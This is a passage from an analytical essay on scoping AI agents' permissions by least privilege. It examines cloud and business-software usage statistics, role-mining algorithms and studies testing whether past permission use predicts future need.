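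### Why code is stronger evidence than a log

When an app's code cannot use a permission, that is better evidence of excess than a log in which the permission does not appear. Let C be the set of permissions that a program's code is able to exercise, and let G and E(w) now describe the program instead of a person. Anything the program uses must belong to both G and C, so

E(w) ⊆ G ∩ C for every window w.

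No task that the program can perform requires a permission in G \ C, so such a permission will never appear in the log unless somebody changes the code. A permission in G \ E(w) has gone unused so far but might be used tomorrow.

Moazen and colleagues describe a popular step, called changed-files, that lists the files a change affects. The step needs permission to read the proposal if someone has proposed the change for review, but needs no permission if someone has put the change directly into the repository. The code contains both routes, but a log that covered only direct changes would make the permission look unnecessary. Removing it would break the step the next time anyone proposed a change for review. Their own system can write rules from observed behaviour, but they regard the result as "a proposal, rather than a proof of least privilege", which a developer should review.

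They also compared their observations with those of COSSETER, a tool that infers permissions from code. In ten of the 46 cases where a comparison was possible, COSSETER listed a permission that the step had not used or a higher level of access than it had used. Closer inspection showed that in six of these the step did not need the permission, because it did the work with a separate credential. In the other four, the step needed the permission only in circumstances that had not arisen, such as when the job had modified files. Ten cases are far too few to give a general rate, but they illustrate that a log of used permissions does not distinguish excess permissions from those a step needs only in some runs.

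Code analysis also makes errors, so no tool can fully justify the claim that a program "cannot use" a permission. In three of the 46 cases, COSSETER missed a permission that the step used, partly because some steps hand their work to another program that COSSETER does not follow. Liao and Xing checked 41 warnings about unused permissions and found that 12 were wrong, mainly because there is no complete and current list of which Android functions need which permissions. A cautious administrator would want both kinds of evidence before removing an important permission.

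For an AI agent, the better evidence is mostly unavailable. A conventional app's code limits what it can do, but an agent's language model decides what to do as it works. If the agent's tools can together exercise every permission it holds, then C equals G and the analysis finds no excess. The analysis can usefully rule out any permission for which the agent has no tool, but many agents can run arbitrary commands on a computer, so there may be nothing to rule out. This is one reason why proposals for trimming agents' access rely so heavily on logs.

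### Microsoft's cloud figures

Microsoft has published figures on cloud services, where companies rent computing power and storage, in three reports: the *2021 State of Cloud Permissions Risks Report*, the *2023 State of Cloud Permissions Risks Report* and the *2024 State of Multicloud Security Report*. The figures cover both people and "workload identities", the accounts that programs use.

| Report | Source of the data | Reported use of permissions | Reported inactivity |
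|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft, 2021 | Risk assessments at over 150 organisations | Over 90% of identities used less than 5% | Over 40% of workload identities |
| Microsoft, 2023 | Over 500 risk assessments | Identities used 1% | Over 60% of all identities |
| Microsoft, 2024 | 209 million identities in customers' clouds | 2% of permissions used | 40% of workload identities |

The 5%, 1% and 2% in the middle column do not show a trend, because the 2021 report measured something different. It gave the share of identities that fall below a threshold of 5%, so the average could be considerably higher. If 91 out of 100 identities used 4% of their permissions and the other nine used half of theirs, the average would be about 8%. The later reports give a single overall percentage without explaining how Microsoft averaged across identities.

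The 2024 wording is particularly hard to interpret. Microsoft writes that customers had granted more than 51,000 permissions, of which 2% were used. With 209 million identities, there would be far more individual grants than that, so 51,000 must be the number of different kinds of permission. The 2% could mean that people and programs used only about 1,000 of those kinds or, as seems more likely, that the average identity used 2% of the permissions it held. The same report gives the ratio of workload identities to human ones as ten to one, although its own counts of 174.3 million and 34.5 million make it about five to one. The general picture may be right, but the figures are not reliable to the percentage point.

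Two factors raise the number of granted permissions and so lower all the percentages. The first is the large number of "super admins", identities that can use every permission on every resource. Microsoft found that they made up more than half of all identities in 2023 and used less than 2% of their permissions on average. An administrator with 40,000 permissions could do a varied job, using 400 different ones in three months, and still have used only 1%. The second factor is the growth in permissions as cloud companies introduce new services. If the total grew to 51,000, her usage would fall to 0.8% although her work had not changed.

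The low percentage is a poor guide to how much access she needs, but an agent that inherited her authority could use any of her idle permissions. She has 39,600 of them before the expansion and 50,600 after it.

Inactive identities also lower the average, because each one counts as zero, but active identities still appear to use few of their permissions. If Microsoft's 2023 average of 1% gave every identity equal weight, and 60% of identities were inactive, then the other 40% used about 2.5% of their permissions on average.

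The reports also advertise Microsoft's permission-management software, which finds and removes unused permissions. Their data come from organisations that had a risk assessment or bought the product, and those organisations may not be typical. They may have asked for help because their permissions were badly managed, or because they were unusually careful. Microsoft credits its software with cutting the share of inactive workload identities from 80% in 2022 to 40% in 2023. A change in the mix of customers could explain some of that drop, and the report does not compare these customers with companies that did not use the software.

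### The denominator in business software

The claim that workers leave 96% of their permissions unused comes from records of 2.4 million workers and 3.6 billion permissions, an average of 1,500 per worker. Oso and Cyera counted a permission as used if the worker exercised it at least once in 90 days. A permission here means one kind of action on one type of resource. In Oso's example, a salesperson who is allowed to read all 500 sales opportunities in a database but reads only one has used 100% of that permission. Counting access to each record separately would have shown even more of it unused.

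The percentage depends much more on which workers are counted. Oso reports that in most applications only 4 in 100 workers did anything over the 90 days, while active workers used 17% of their permissions. The unused share is 96% for all workers and 83% for those who use the software.

The reported 4% overall use is higher than the other figures suggest. If all workers held the same number of permissions, overall use would equal the share of workers who are active multiplied by the share of permissions they use. With 4 active workers in 100, this gives 0.04 × 0.17, or 0.7%. The most likely explanation is that "most applications" describes a typical application, while a few busy ones account for many of the permissions. Oso doesn't break the figures down by application, so we can't check this.

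Still, the 4% and the 17% allow a rough estimate of where the unused access lies. If both figures describe the same pool of permissions, active users hold 4/17 of it, or about 24%. The other 76% belongs to people who did nothing in the application concerned, and makes up about four fifths of all unused access. A company could remove that part by closing unused accounts, much as Android resets permissions for apps that nobody opens. It would not have to decide which individual permissions an active worker needs, which is the harder task that usage-based scoping is meant to perform.

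The dormant accounts matter for agents when they belong to current employees. If an employee never opens an application, her agent might still inherit her account there, and might well use it. A former employee's account is dangerous if stolen, but nobody will send an agent to work with it. Oso's published figures don't separate the two kinds of account, so the share of access that agents could inherit but their users leave idle is unknown. For an application the user does work in, 83% is the better estimate of the idle share.

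Oso's finding that workers touched 9% of the sensitive data they could reach comes from a separate measure, which counts individual records. Its result also depends heavily on the denominator. Oso gives the example of a customer-service team of 200 people who can each open all 50,000 customer records. Over 90 days, the team opens 4,000 different records, or 8% of the total. Counting each person's access to each record separately gives 200 × 50,000, or 10 million, potential uses. If only one person opened each of the 4,000 records, the team used 0.04% of its access. Even if all 150 people who logged in had opened all 4,000, the figure would be 6%.

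Neither count measures how much access the team needs, because a customer-service worker can't know in advance who will call next. She may need records she has never opened, which makes them different from an unused permission to delete records.

The 2.4 million "workers" in Oso's sample may not all be people. An earlier version of the report called them "end users" and noted that a user could be a person, a service or an AI agent. The companies in the sample had also chosen to buy access-control or data-security tools. Oso presents them as firms that already take security seriously, which suggests that other firms would do worse. But Oso also wrote that its customers' systems are designed to give people broad permissions so that their work isn't held up, which could make their figures worse than average. To resolve these doubts, outsiders would need the underlying data, or similar data from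 a company with no commercial interest in the results.

Even with generous allowances for all this, premise 1 looks true of people at work. If the figure for active users of business software were three times too low, they would still be using only half of their permissions, and Microsoft's cloud figures are lower still. Most of the phone studies suggest the opposite, probably because phone permissions are granted differently. An Android developer chooses permissions one by one for a single app and typically includes one or two too many. An employee usually receives a whole role at once, and an agent that inherits her authority gets all of it.

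The percentages also don't measure how dangerous each unused permission is. Oso found that 31% of workers could modify or delete sensitive data, and that administrators make up about 5% of users in many companies but nearly 30% in some. Two companies with the same share of unused permissions can therefore face very different risks.

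## Role mining: finding permission sets in grants and in logs

Employees get much of their unused access through overly broad roles, and researchers have spent about two decades trying to compute better ones from companies' records. Role mining searches records of many people's access for sets of permissions that belong together. If it could discover what a job requires, a company could limit an agent to the permissions in its user's mined role instead of those in her personal log, which may have gaps. Whether this works depends largely on which permissions the records show, those people hold or those they use.

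### Factoring a table of grants

Vaidya, Atluri and colleagues, in *Role Mining in the Presence of Noise*, state the role mining problem in the form that three of them introduced in 2007. The input is a table, UPA, with a row for each of m users and a column for each of n permissions. It has a 1 where the user holds the permission and a 0 elsewhere. The output is two smaller tables. UA shows which of k roles each user gets, and PA shows which permissions each role contains. A user receives a permission if at least one of her roles contains it, which is what the symbol ⊗ stands for here:

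UPA = UA ⊗ PA, with k as small as possible.

Vaidya and colleagues give an example of a company with four users and five permissions, whose records contain four mistakes. An administrator forgot to remove permissions p4 and p5 from user u1 and p4 from u4, and wrongly revoked p1 from u3.

| User | Correct grants, p1 to p5 | Recorded grants, p1 to p5 |
|---|---|---|
| u1 | 1 1 1 0 0 | 1 1 1 1 1 |
| u2 | 0 0 1 0 1 | 0 0 1 0 1 |
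| u3 | 1 1 1 0 1 | 0 1 1 0 1 |
| u4 | 1 1 1 0 0 | 1 1 1 1 0 |

The correct grants need only two roles, A = {p1, p2, p3} and B = {p3, p5}. Users u1 and u4 get A, u2 gets B, and u3 gets both.

But the company has only the recorded grants, and those require at least three roles. User u2 holds p5 but neither p1 nor p2, so the role that gives u2 p5 can't contain either of them. User u3 holds p2 but not p1, so u3 must get p2 from a different role, which can't contain p1. User u4 must then get p1 from a third role. The roles B, C = {p2, p3} and D = {p1, p4} are enough. User u1 gets all three, u2 gets B, u3 gets B and C, and u4 gets C and D.

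This solution is optimal, and it reproduces all four mistakes. It also makes one worse, because the forgotten p4 is now part of role D, so anyone who later receives D will also get p4.

Finding the smallest number of roles is NP-complete, so no known method is fast on every large table. Ene, Horne and colleagues reported in 2008 that even approximating the minimum is NP-complete, but they could solve the cases that arose in practice within minutes, which suggests that computing power is not the main obstacle.

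A table of grants doesn't show which permissions people use. If two companies have identical grants, an exact miner will compute the same roles for both, even if everyone at one company uses all their permissions and hardly anyone at the other uses any. Every user keeps the same permissions as before, so an agent given all its user's mined roles again inherits the user's full authority.

Role mining preserves existing authorisations by design. *Minimizing the Number of Roles in Bottom-Up Role-Mining using Maximal Biclique Enumeration* (2024) calls this "a basic soundness requirement", which makes sense for a company that wants to reorganise its permissions without interrupting anyone's work. The objective is the same when a language model does the mining. In *Towards Harnessing the Power of LLMs for ABAC Policy Mining* (2025), the prompt instructs the model to find the smallest set of rules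 that allows every permitted request in the data and no denied one.

### What approximate methods remove

Since real records contain mistakes, Vaidya and colleagues also consider methods that don't have to reproduce every cell. The δ-approx version finds the fewest roles whose combined grants differ from the recorded ones in at most δ cells. The MinNoise version fixes the number of roles and minimises the number of cells that differ.

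A greedy algorithm tested on the δ-approx version treats the set of permissions shared by each pair of users as a candidate role. It repeatedly adds the candidate that accounts for the most remaining 1s, and stops when at most δ are left. The algorithm can drop a recorded permission but never adds one, so it may correct an excess grant but cannot restore a permission that someone wrongly revoked.

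Applied to the recorded grants above with a tolerance of one cell, this algorithm first picks {p1, p2, p3, p4}, which u1 and u4 share and which accounts for eight of the 14 grants. It then picks {p3, p5}, which accounts for five more, and stops. It keeps all three excess grants and drops only u3's p2, which u3 should have. Two users hold p4 together with p1, p2 and p3, so p4 looks like part of a job. A MinNoise search for two roles would not recover A and B either, because A and B differ from the recorded grants in four cells and the greedy algorithm's roles differ in only one.

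Four mistakes in 20 cells is a harsh test, and the algorithm did much better in Vaidya and colleagues' experiments. They generated data for 100 or 200 users with 200 permissions and inserted random errors equal to 1% to 30% of the number of grants. The algorithm was most accurate when δ matched the true error rate, and it dropped more correct grants when they set δ higher.

However, a company seldom knows its error rate, and its excess grants are unlikely to be random. Vaidya and colleagues acknowledge this objection but think random errors are realistic for a company that has no roles or policies yet. When a company grants permissions in bundles, an unnecessary permission appears in the row of everyone who received the bundle, so it looks as regular as the permissions they need.

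On nine real data sets, Vaidya and colleagues found that 40% of the roles were enough to cover 90% of the grants in almost every case. They suggest that the remaining grants are more likely to be mistakes, or that an administrator should at least examine them individually. Examining them is safer, because the algorithm drops these grants only for being shared by few people. An emergency deletion right is necessary even if only one administrator holds it. Many people hold the two thousand permissions in Google Cloud's Project Editor role, but someone like Anita doesn't need most of them.

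### Weighting permissions by use

Logs provide the missing information about use. In an IBM patent, *Role Mining with User Attribution Using Generative Models*, Chari, Molloy and Park (2015) describe a way to mine roles from logs that they first published in 2012. They adapted a topic model, a statistical method that finds the subjects of a collection of texts from the words that tend to occur together. They treat each user as a document, each permission as a word, and the number of times the user used the permission as the word count, so the topics the model finds are the roles.

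The model estimates how strongly each user is associated with each role, and each role with each permission. A working system needs definite assignments, so a second step gives each user her most probable roles and each role its most probable permissions. It then adds or removes roles and permissions as long as this brings the result closer to the recorded assignments. Chari and colleagues let the measure of closeness penalise excess permissions more heavily than missing ones. For example, if an excess permission counts three times as much as a missing one, this step will not add a role that supplies two missing permissions and one excess one.

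Actions performed more often get higher weights. Chari and colleagues say that an action someone has performed only once is unimportant to her role, while one she performs every month matters more. This works well for everyday tasks but badly for the invoice analyst, who consults the archive of closed years only for the audit. It would also give a lot of weight to the clerk's weekly lookups of his colleagues' salaries.

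The method found 25 roles in a set of firewall permissions in 88 seconds, while an earlier probabilistic method took 28.6 hours. On a customer's administrative permissions, with 15 roles, it made fewer errors of both kinds than the earlier method, with 594 excess assignments and 2,298 missing ones compared with 1,041 and 2,572. On the firewall data it did worse on both counts. These results are weak evidence about mining from logs, because the patent's tests mostly used tables of grants in which every permission had the same weight.

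The patent also proposes a variant of the model that associates roles with attributes such as department and work location, so it can suggest roles for new employees who have not used any permissions yet. In a test on 24 held-out users, the model concentrated its predictions on a few roles for each person. Such predictions could still be wrong, and Chari and colleagues expect an administrator to review them.

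### Logs as a lower bound

People may hold permissions that do not appear in a log. In *Mining Attribute-Based Access Control Policies from Logs* (2014), Xu and Stoller therefore treat the log as a lower bound on people's permissions and let the mined policy include some permissions that are not in the log.

Xu and Stoller's algorithm derives attribute rules from a log and the attributes of users and resources. In one example, the log has three entries for a university course: an instructor added scores to the gradebook, the instructor read them, and a teaching assistant added scores. From these entries, the algorithm derives a rule that anyone who teaches a course may add and read scores in its gradebook. The rule also lets the assistant read scores, which the log never shows him doing. This extra permission is correct because the rule is identical to the one Xu and Stoller used to generate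 the example.

The algorithm looks for rules that minimise

size of the rules + w × (unlogged permissions they grant ÷ number of users).

Short rules tend to cover people and resources that the log does not mention, and the weight w limits this. Xu and Stoller set w = 50c − 15, where c is the log's completeness, the share of all authorised permissions that appear in it. The weight rises from 15 at 60% completeness to 35 at 100%, because a permission's absence from a nearly complete log is stronger evidence that it was not authorised. A company would have to estimate c, but a rough estimate appears to be enough. When the true figure was 80%, estimates between 70% and 90% changed the similarity score for three test policies by at most 0.04.

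A mined policy can be scored by dividing the number of permissions that both it and the original policy grant by the number that at least one of them grants. If a log is 60% complete, a policy that copies it scores 0.60. Xu and Stoller's algorithm averaged 0.95 at that level of completeness, and fewer than 3% of the permissions it granted were absent from the original policy.

These results are impressive, but the conditions were favourable. Xu and Stoller had no real logs, so they generated logs from policies already written as attribute rules, then mined those logs for attribute rules. They also assumed that the original policy was correct. In a real company, a miner that fully recovered the existing policy would recover its excess access too. An agent governed by that policy would again inherit all of its user's access, including the excess, so a high similarity score is desirable only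 if the company's original grants were sound.

The lower bound also affects how to judge other miners. Xu and Stoller report that on real logs, the topic model's policies contained at most 0.52% unlogged permissions, which its developers considered a good result. It is good only if the logs were about 99% complete. If people held many legitimate permissions they had not used yet, a policy that fit the logs this closely would withhold nearly all of them.

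In an extended version, Xu and Stoller (2018) add a penalty for each logged permission that the policy leaves out, in proportion to how often people used it. The policy can then omit a rare entry that may record a use nobody should have allowed. But as with the topic model, weighting by frequency makes the policy more likely to keep permissions used for regular snooping and to drop those needed for the annual visit to the archive.

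### Rhapsody and sparse logs

*Preventing privilege abuse using policy analysis and policy mining* (Cotrini Jimenez, 2019) presents Rhapsody, an algorithm for sparse logs, which contain less than 10% of all the requests that users could make. Like Xu and Stoller's algorithm, Rhapsody mines attribute rules, but it penalizes a rule much more heavily for giving a permission to a group that has never used it.

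Earlier miners often judge a rule by its confidence, the share of the possible requests it covers that appear in the log as authorised. Cotrini Jimenez shows how this measure can mislead, using an example with 48 users and one permission. Twelve of the 16 French users have used the permission, so the rule "French users may have it" has a confidence of 0.75. Eight of the 12 engineers have used it, so the rule "engineers may have it" has a confidence of only 0.67. But none of the French technicians, who make up the other four French users, has used the permission, so the higher-scoring rule gives access to a group with no record of needing it.

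Rhapsody instead gives each rule the confidence of its weakest sizeable subgroup:

reliability(r) = the lowest confidence among r and all narrower versions of r that cover at least T possible requests.

With T = 4, the rule for French users has a reliability of 0 because of the technicians. The rule for engineers has a reliability of 0.5 because only half of the eight American engineers have used the permission, although all four French engineers have. Rhapsody returns every rule that covers at least T possible requests, has a reliability of at least K, covers no denied request and has no shorter equivalent. If K is 0.3, it returns the rule for engineers, which gives four American engineers a permission they have not used.

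The example also includes American secretaries, who have not used the permission either. Under the organisation's security policy, they should have it and the French technicians should not. Nothing in the log distinguishes the two groups, so Rhapsody withholds the permission from both. Like Saltzer and Schroeder, Cotrini Jimenez prefers a mistaken refusal to a mistaken grant, and he adds that few people will need a permission nobody in their group has requested.

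Cotrini Jimenez tested Rhapsody on two access logs from Amazon, a log of students entering a computer lab at ETH Zurich, and artificial data. One of the Amazon logs covered more than 12,000 users and 7,000 permissions, and fewer than 7% of users had requested any given permission. He gave each miner a random 80% of the log and checked how many of the remaining authorised requests its rules would allow. Rhapsody's rules allowed more than 80% of them in most cases, and they allowed almost no requests that had been denied. Xu and Stoller's algorithm allowed almost none of the authorised requests on sparse logs.

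That comparison is weaker evidence against Xu and Stoller's algorithm than it looks, because they designed it for logs that contain most of the permissions people are entitled to. Cotrini Jimenez chose the missing requests at random, so his test measures how well a miner fills gaps in one log, not how well it predicts what people will need in future. He also penalises a miner for granting any permission that does not appear in the log, including permissions the organisation's policy allows, which Xu and Stoller would count as successes.

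All of these miners produce draft policies. Xu and Stoller describe their mined policies as a starting point for administrators, and *Auditing the Hand-Written Inputs of Learned Access Control* (2026) endorses an earlier conclusion that no mining algorithm produces a completely accurate policy, so people have to revise the result.

### What colleagues' records add to one person's

A mined role can cover a permission that the user hasn't needed yet but her colleagues have. Let E(w) again be the permissions she exercised in the observation window and G the permissions she holds. Let B_q contain every permission that at least a fraction q of her colleagues used in the same window. An agent could then receive

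H = E(w) ∪ (G ∩ B_q).

Restricting borrowed permissions to G keeps the agent within its user's authority. Because H contains all of E(w), borrowing cannot increase under-privilege or reduce over-privilege compared with usage-based scoping.

Suppose the invoice analyst and her ten colleagues each have a one-in-four chance of consulting the archive in any 90-day window. If they do so independently, at least one colleague will use it in about 94% of windows (1 − 0.75¹⁰). The analyst's agent would then almost always have the archive permission, even though she would use the archive herself in only about a quarter of windows.

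Borrowing can leave an agent with many more idle permissions. Suppose the analyst and her ten colleagues all use the same 12 permissions, and each also uses eight that nobody else does. One colleague's eight include the archive. If the analyst holds all of these permissions and her agent may borrow any that a colleague has used, the agent gets 100 permissions instead of 20. It can now finish the task, which needs eight of them, but it has 92 idle permissions instead of 13.

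Requiring at least three colleagues to have used a permission would bring the agent back to 20 permissions and remove its access to the archive again. Even if each of the ten colleagues had a one-in-four chance of using the archive in a given window, three or more would have used it in only about 47% of windows. There is no obviously correct threshold. Cotrini Jimenez found that Rhapsody worked best when K was close to the share of all possible requests that the log recorded as authorised, which is very low in a sparse log. At K = 0.07, a rule may give a permission to 100 people even if only seven of them have ever used it.

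Colleagues' records also help less when everyone needs a permission at the same time, because they fill gaps in one person's log only if someone else did similar work during the period it covers. If the whole team opens the archive for the January audit and nobody opens it in summer, a log for July to September won't show any use of the archive, however many people it includes.

An agent's work may also differ from that of everyone in the log. *PRISM* (2026), which proposes a way to minimise agents' tool permissions, objects that role mining needs a historical record, which a newly deployed agent doesn't have. It adds that fitting a permission set to such a record doesn't show whether the agent can complete its task with only those permissions. Logs of the user's colleagues can supply the missing record, but the only way to find out whether the reduced permissions are enough is to try the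 task with them or analyse what it requires.

Even then, there may be no single smallest set for a miner to find. *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (2026) examined the permission tables that Microsoft and Google publish for their services. Roughly 30% to 33% of tasks in Microsoft Graph, the interface to Microsoft's business services, and 3.2% of Google tasks had more than one minimal grant, and the alternatives always authorised different operations. A log can show which alternative people have used, but that one may not be the least dangerous to give an agent.

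## How well past use predicts later need

Premise 2 is that people don't need access they have long left unused. Figures on unused access cannot confirm this because they only cover past use. Testing it requires building a policy from one stretch of a log and checking it against what people did next. Two studies have done this with real cloud logs, one from a small software company and the other from 11 roles inside Amazon. Both found that past use predicts most later requests very well, but neither provides much evidence about rare ones.

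### Scoring a policy as a forecast

In *Mining Least Privilege Attribute Based Access Control Policies*, Sanders and Yue (2019) treat an access policy as a set of predictions about what people will need to do. They build the policy from an observation period and score it on the period immediately after.

Suppose the invoice analyst's employer bases a policy on the 20 permissions she used in the last 90 days. Over the next 90 days, she again uses 20 of her 200 permissions, but only 18 are the same.

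| | Used in the next 90 days | Not used |
|---|---:|---:|
| Policy allows | 18 (true positives) | 2 (false positives) |
| Policy refuses | 2 (false negatives) | 178 (true negatives) |

Two rates describe the result:

true positive rate = true positives ÷ everything used = 18 ÷ 20 = 90%

false positive rate = false positives ÷ everything not used = 2 ÷ 180 = 1.1%

The true positive rate measures under-privilege, since any shortfall from 100% is access the user wanted and the policy refused. The false positive rate measures over-privilege, but it treats use as a stand-in for need, so granting an emergency permission counts as an error in every period without an emergency. Letting the agent inherit all of the user's permissions would score 100% on both rates, because it grants every permission whether or not the user exercises it.

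The test is fair only if the researchers split the log by date. If they split it at random, they build the policy partly from requests that came after the ones it has to predict. For example, if an employee moves from accounts to marketing in June, a random split puts some of her marketing requests into the training data, so the policy covers her new work from the start. With a split at the end of May, she moves when the policy is already in force, as she would in a real company.

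### Sixteen months at one software company

Sanders and Yue obtained 4.7 million log entries from a company that sells online software and uses 77 AWS services. The entries cover 38 users over 16 months from March 2017. The company had an "allow all" policy, so permissions rarely blocked anyone's work. This makes the data unusually informative, because people stop making requests when a company refuses many of them, and the log then understates what they need.

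Sanders and Yue mined the log for attribute rules. The log contained 1,748 attributes, such as the user's name and the region. They used the 15 most common in most of their tests and the top 40 in one. They also merged values that were too specific to be useful. For example, they replaced each internet address with a US state or a country because the company's administrators said users often change addresses.

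Their algorithm then works in rounds:

1. It finds combinations of attribute values that appear in at least a certain share of the log entries, usually 10%.
2. It turns each combination into a candidate rule, such as "anyone may read stored files in the Ohio region".
3. It scores the candidates, adds the best one to the policy and sets aside the entries which that rule covers.
4. It repeats these steps on the remaining entries until none are left.

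The finished policy therefore allows everything that happened in the observation period, plus whatever else fits the rules. The score decides how much else:

score = coverage + ω × (1 − excess)

Coverage is the share of the remaining log entries that the rule would allow. Excess is the share of all valid combinations of attribute values that it would allow without any remaining entry to justify them. The weight ω sets the balance between the two. Take a broad rule with 50% coverage and 10% excess, and a narrow one with 30% coverage and 1% excess. With ω = 1, the broad rule wins by 1.40 to 1.29. With ω = 10, the narrow rule wins by 10.2 to 9.5. (Sanders and Yue's discussion of their results has the weight working in the opposite direction, so they may have applied it differently from the printed formula.)

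Sanders and Yue varied ω to produce policies ranging from strict to lax, then plotted the true positive rate against the false positive rate. The area under this curve measures how good the forecast is, and a perfect forecast scores 1. Attribute rules built on 30 days of data scored 0.9973. A simple method that grants the permissions people exercised in a window of between 3 and 120 days scored 0.9269.

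The simple method's lower score matters because the method is essentially usage-based scoping. With 30 days of data, the attribute rules allowed more of the requests people later made than the simple method did with 120 days, and less unused access than the simple method did with three days. Unlike a list of past permissions, an attribute rule can restrict an action to one region and can give others access based on one person's activity, because it need not name a user.

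Part of the gap may come from the scoring. This comparison used 40 attributes, and a list that allows an action in every region gets a false positive for each region where the user never works. But whether the policy can use attributes at all seems to matter much more than the exact formula for rating candidate rules. When Sanders and Yue tried several versions of Xu and Stoller's formula in a test with fewer attributes, the area stayed between 0.992 and 0.998.

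Both methods are less accurate than their scores suggest, because the true positive rate counts every request, so an action performed a thousand times counts a thousand times. In the first month, the average active user made 9,138 requests of 66 different kinds. If a policy refused ten of those kinds, and the user had tried each of the ten only once, it would still allow 99.9% of the requests while refusing 15% of the kinds. One of the ten could be reading the archive that the invoice analyst's agent needs.

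A low false positive rate can still allow many unused combinations. With 40 attributes, there were between 1.5 and 8.6 billion valid combinations, so a rate of 1% means the policy allows at least 15 million that nobody used.

Sanders and Yue left out automated accounts because these behaved so consistently that a policy taken straight from the log made few errors of either kind. Their results therefore cover only people, who are harder to predict. An AI agent is also a program, but it may do something different every day, so it may not be as predictable as a nightly backup.

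An earlier study, *Minimizing Privilege Assignment Errors in Cloud Services* (Sanders and Yue, 2018), compared the simple method with two kinds of machine learning on 5.2 million AWS log entries. According to the 2019 paper, the simple method did quite well against the more sophisticated methods when both kinds of error counted equally. A user's own history is therefore a reasonable starting point, at least when the alternatives must also express their results as roles.

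### How long to look back

A longer observation window brings in more of the access people will need, along with more that they have stopped using. Sanders and Yue compared five lengths, using the smaller set of 15 attributes:

| Observation window | Area under the curve |
|---|---:|
| 7 days | 0.9963 |
| 15 days | 0.9985 |
| 30 days | 0.9993 |
| 45 days | 0.9991 |
| 60 days | 0.9987 |

The results are weak evidence for a 30-day rule. A 30-day window scored best, but the differences are tiny, and rare requests, which a longer window would help with, barely affect the score.

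A long window also has drawbacks. It retains the permissions of a job someone has left. In a patent application, *Assigning Privileges In An Access Control System* (2020), Sanders and Yue warn that training on older, less relevant permissions may make predictions less accurate. They observe that people use quite different permissions on weekdays and at weekends. One of their remedies is to extend the window backwards until it contains enough days of the right type. To predict weekend work from ten days of data, for instance, the system would use the last ten weekend days, which span about five weeks. The same idea might help with the January audit, for which last January is probably a better guide than last November.

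Short windows of past use look less reliable when we count kinds of action instead of requests. Active users at the software company averaged 66 different actions in the first month and 63 in the last, but 168 over the full 16 months. The first month's average is about 39% of the long-run figure. These averages cover different groups, with 17 people active in the first month, 26 in the last and 38 at some point. A few very busy users could also account for much of the gap, because the standard deviation was larger than the average in every period. Still, the most likely explanation is that people kept dropping some actions and taking up others.

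Their choice of services was steadier. In the first month, the average user worked with 13 AWS services, 57% of the 23 they used over the whole period. A policy that grants whole services should block less future work than one that grants single actions, but it also permits every unused action in those services.

The length of the window matters for infrequent work. If someone needs a permission at random times, once every d days on average, a policy based on the last w days of use would refuse a fraction e^(−w/d) of her attempts to use it, by the same calculation as for the emergency deletion right.

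| Average time between uses | 30-day window | 90-day window | 365-day window |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| One week | 1.4% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |
| One month | 37% | 5% | under 0.1% |
| Three months | 72% | 37% | 2% |
| One year | 92% | 78% | 37% |

For work that doesn't follow a calendar, a 90-day window works well for weekly needs and fairly well for monthly ones, but it would refuse more than a third of quarterly needs. For work that does follow a calendar, a 90-day window covers every monthly report but no annual audits, while a 13-month window covers both. So premise 2 is fairly safe for permissions that anyone who needed them would use every week or two. It is often false for quarterly and annual work, and a high overall success rate would not show this.

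### Tightening a policy without copying the log

A policy can also fail by following the log too literally. If it allows only the files someone has already opened, it will refuse any new file they need. In *Automatically Reducing Privilege for Access Control Policies*, D'Antoni, Ding and colleagues (2024) deal with this by starting from the policy a company already has. Their tool, IAM-PolicyRefiner, searches for the tightest version that still allows every logged request. The new version must not allow anything the old one refused, and it must keep the old one's structure so that a person can check the changes.

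Their example is a class whose teaching assistants upload graded work. The instructor does not yet know which folders they will use, so she lets them perform any action whose name begins with "Put" on any file in the class's storage. The log then shows the assistants uploading two files:

- plclass/fall/grade/h1/luke.doc
- plclass/fall/grade/t1/jane.doc

For each part of a rule, the tool finds the narrowest pattern that fits every value in the log. Here both paths begin with plclass/fall/grade/, so the new rule allows uploads anywhere in that folder, including uploads of files that do not exist yet. The assistants can no longer overwrite the students' original submissions, which are in another folder. They also lose the other "Put" actions, such as changing who may open a file, because the log contains only ordinary uploads.

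D'Antoni and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, exactly one tightest policy of this kind exists and their method finds it. The proof covers only how well the policy fits the log, not how well it fits what people need. They assume that the log contains no malicious requests, on the grounds that companies often give an application a trial run before launching it. This assumption is reasonable for a trial run, but less so for a year of ordinary office work.

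They tested the tool on 11 roles from four AWS accounts that colleagues had volunteered, with three months of logs for each role. On average, it removed 76% of the actions a role allowed. The smallest cut was 43%, for a role that went from seven actions to four, and the largest was 99%, for one that went from 235 to two. Across all the roles combined, the number of actions fell by 95%, from 1,278 to 67. This is higher than the average per role because the broadest roles lost the most.

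To see whether such cuts would have blocked legitimate work, D'Antoni and colleagues built each role's policy from only the first part of its log, then checked what share of all the requests in the log it allowed. The first 5% of the log was enough to allow every request for six roles, and half the log was enough for all 11. With 10% of the log, however, one role's policy allowed only 62% of requests. That figure includes the requests used to build the policy, which it must allow, so it allowed only about 58% of the later ones.

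In logs whose early part predicted the rest badly, requests to create resources or write data came first, and requests to delete or move them came later. However many early requests there were, they were a poor sample of the whole job. An agent would face the same problem if its user had just started a project, because her log would show her setting things up when she might want the agent's help closing them down.

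The test with half the log produced no refusals. In one way, this is a stronger result than Sanders and Yue's near-perfect rates, where frequency weighting could hide some refusals. But if requests arrived at a steady pace, the second half covers only about six weeks, so the test can't show how well past use predicts quarterly or annual work. The roles also came from development accounts, and either a program or a person may use an AWS role. If programs used several of the 11 roles, Sanders and Yue would have expected good predictions.

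For six other roles, D'Antoni and colleagues had the tool write a rule refusing the actions that AWS listed as unused for 180 days. At first, the rule refused everything. The lists contained actions from different services, such as deleting a function and creating a group of logs, whose names had no common beginning, so the narrowest pattern that fitted them all was "any action". A version that kept separate names worked, and it cut the allowed actions by 57% on average.

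As this failure shows, software that generalises a little too far from the permissions people use leaves them with some spare access, whereas generalising too far from the ones they don't use takes away access they were using yesterday.

### Google's and AWS's recommendations

Google's recommender tries to fill the gaps in a person's history. A 90-day record can miss holidays and jobs that run very infrequently, as Wang and Yadav (2019) note in *Exploring the machine learning models behind Cloud IAM Recommender*. Their model learns which permissions people tend to use together. It also treats similar names, and inclusion in the same role predefined by Google, as signs that permissions are related.

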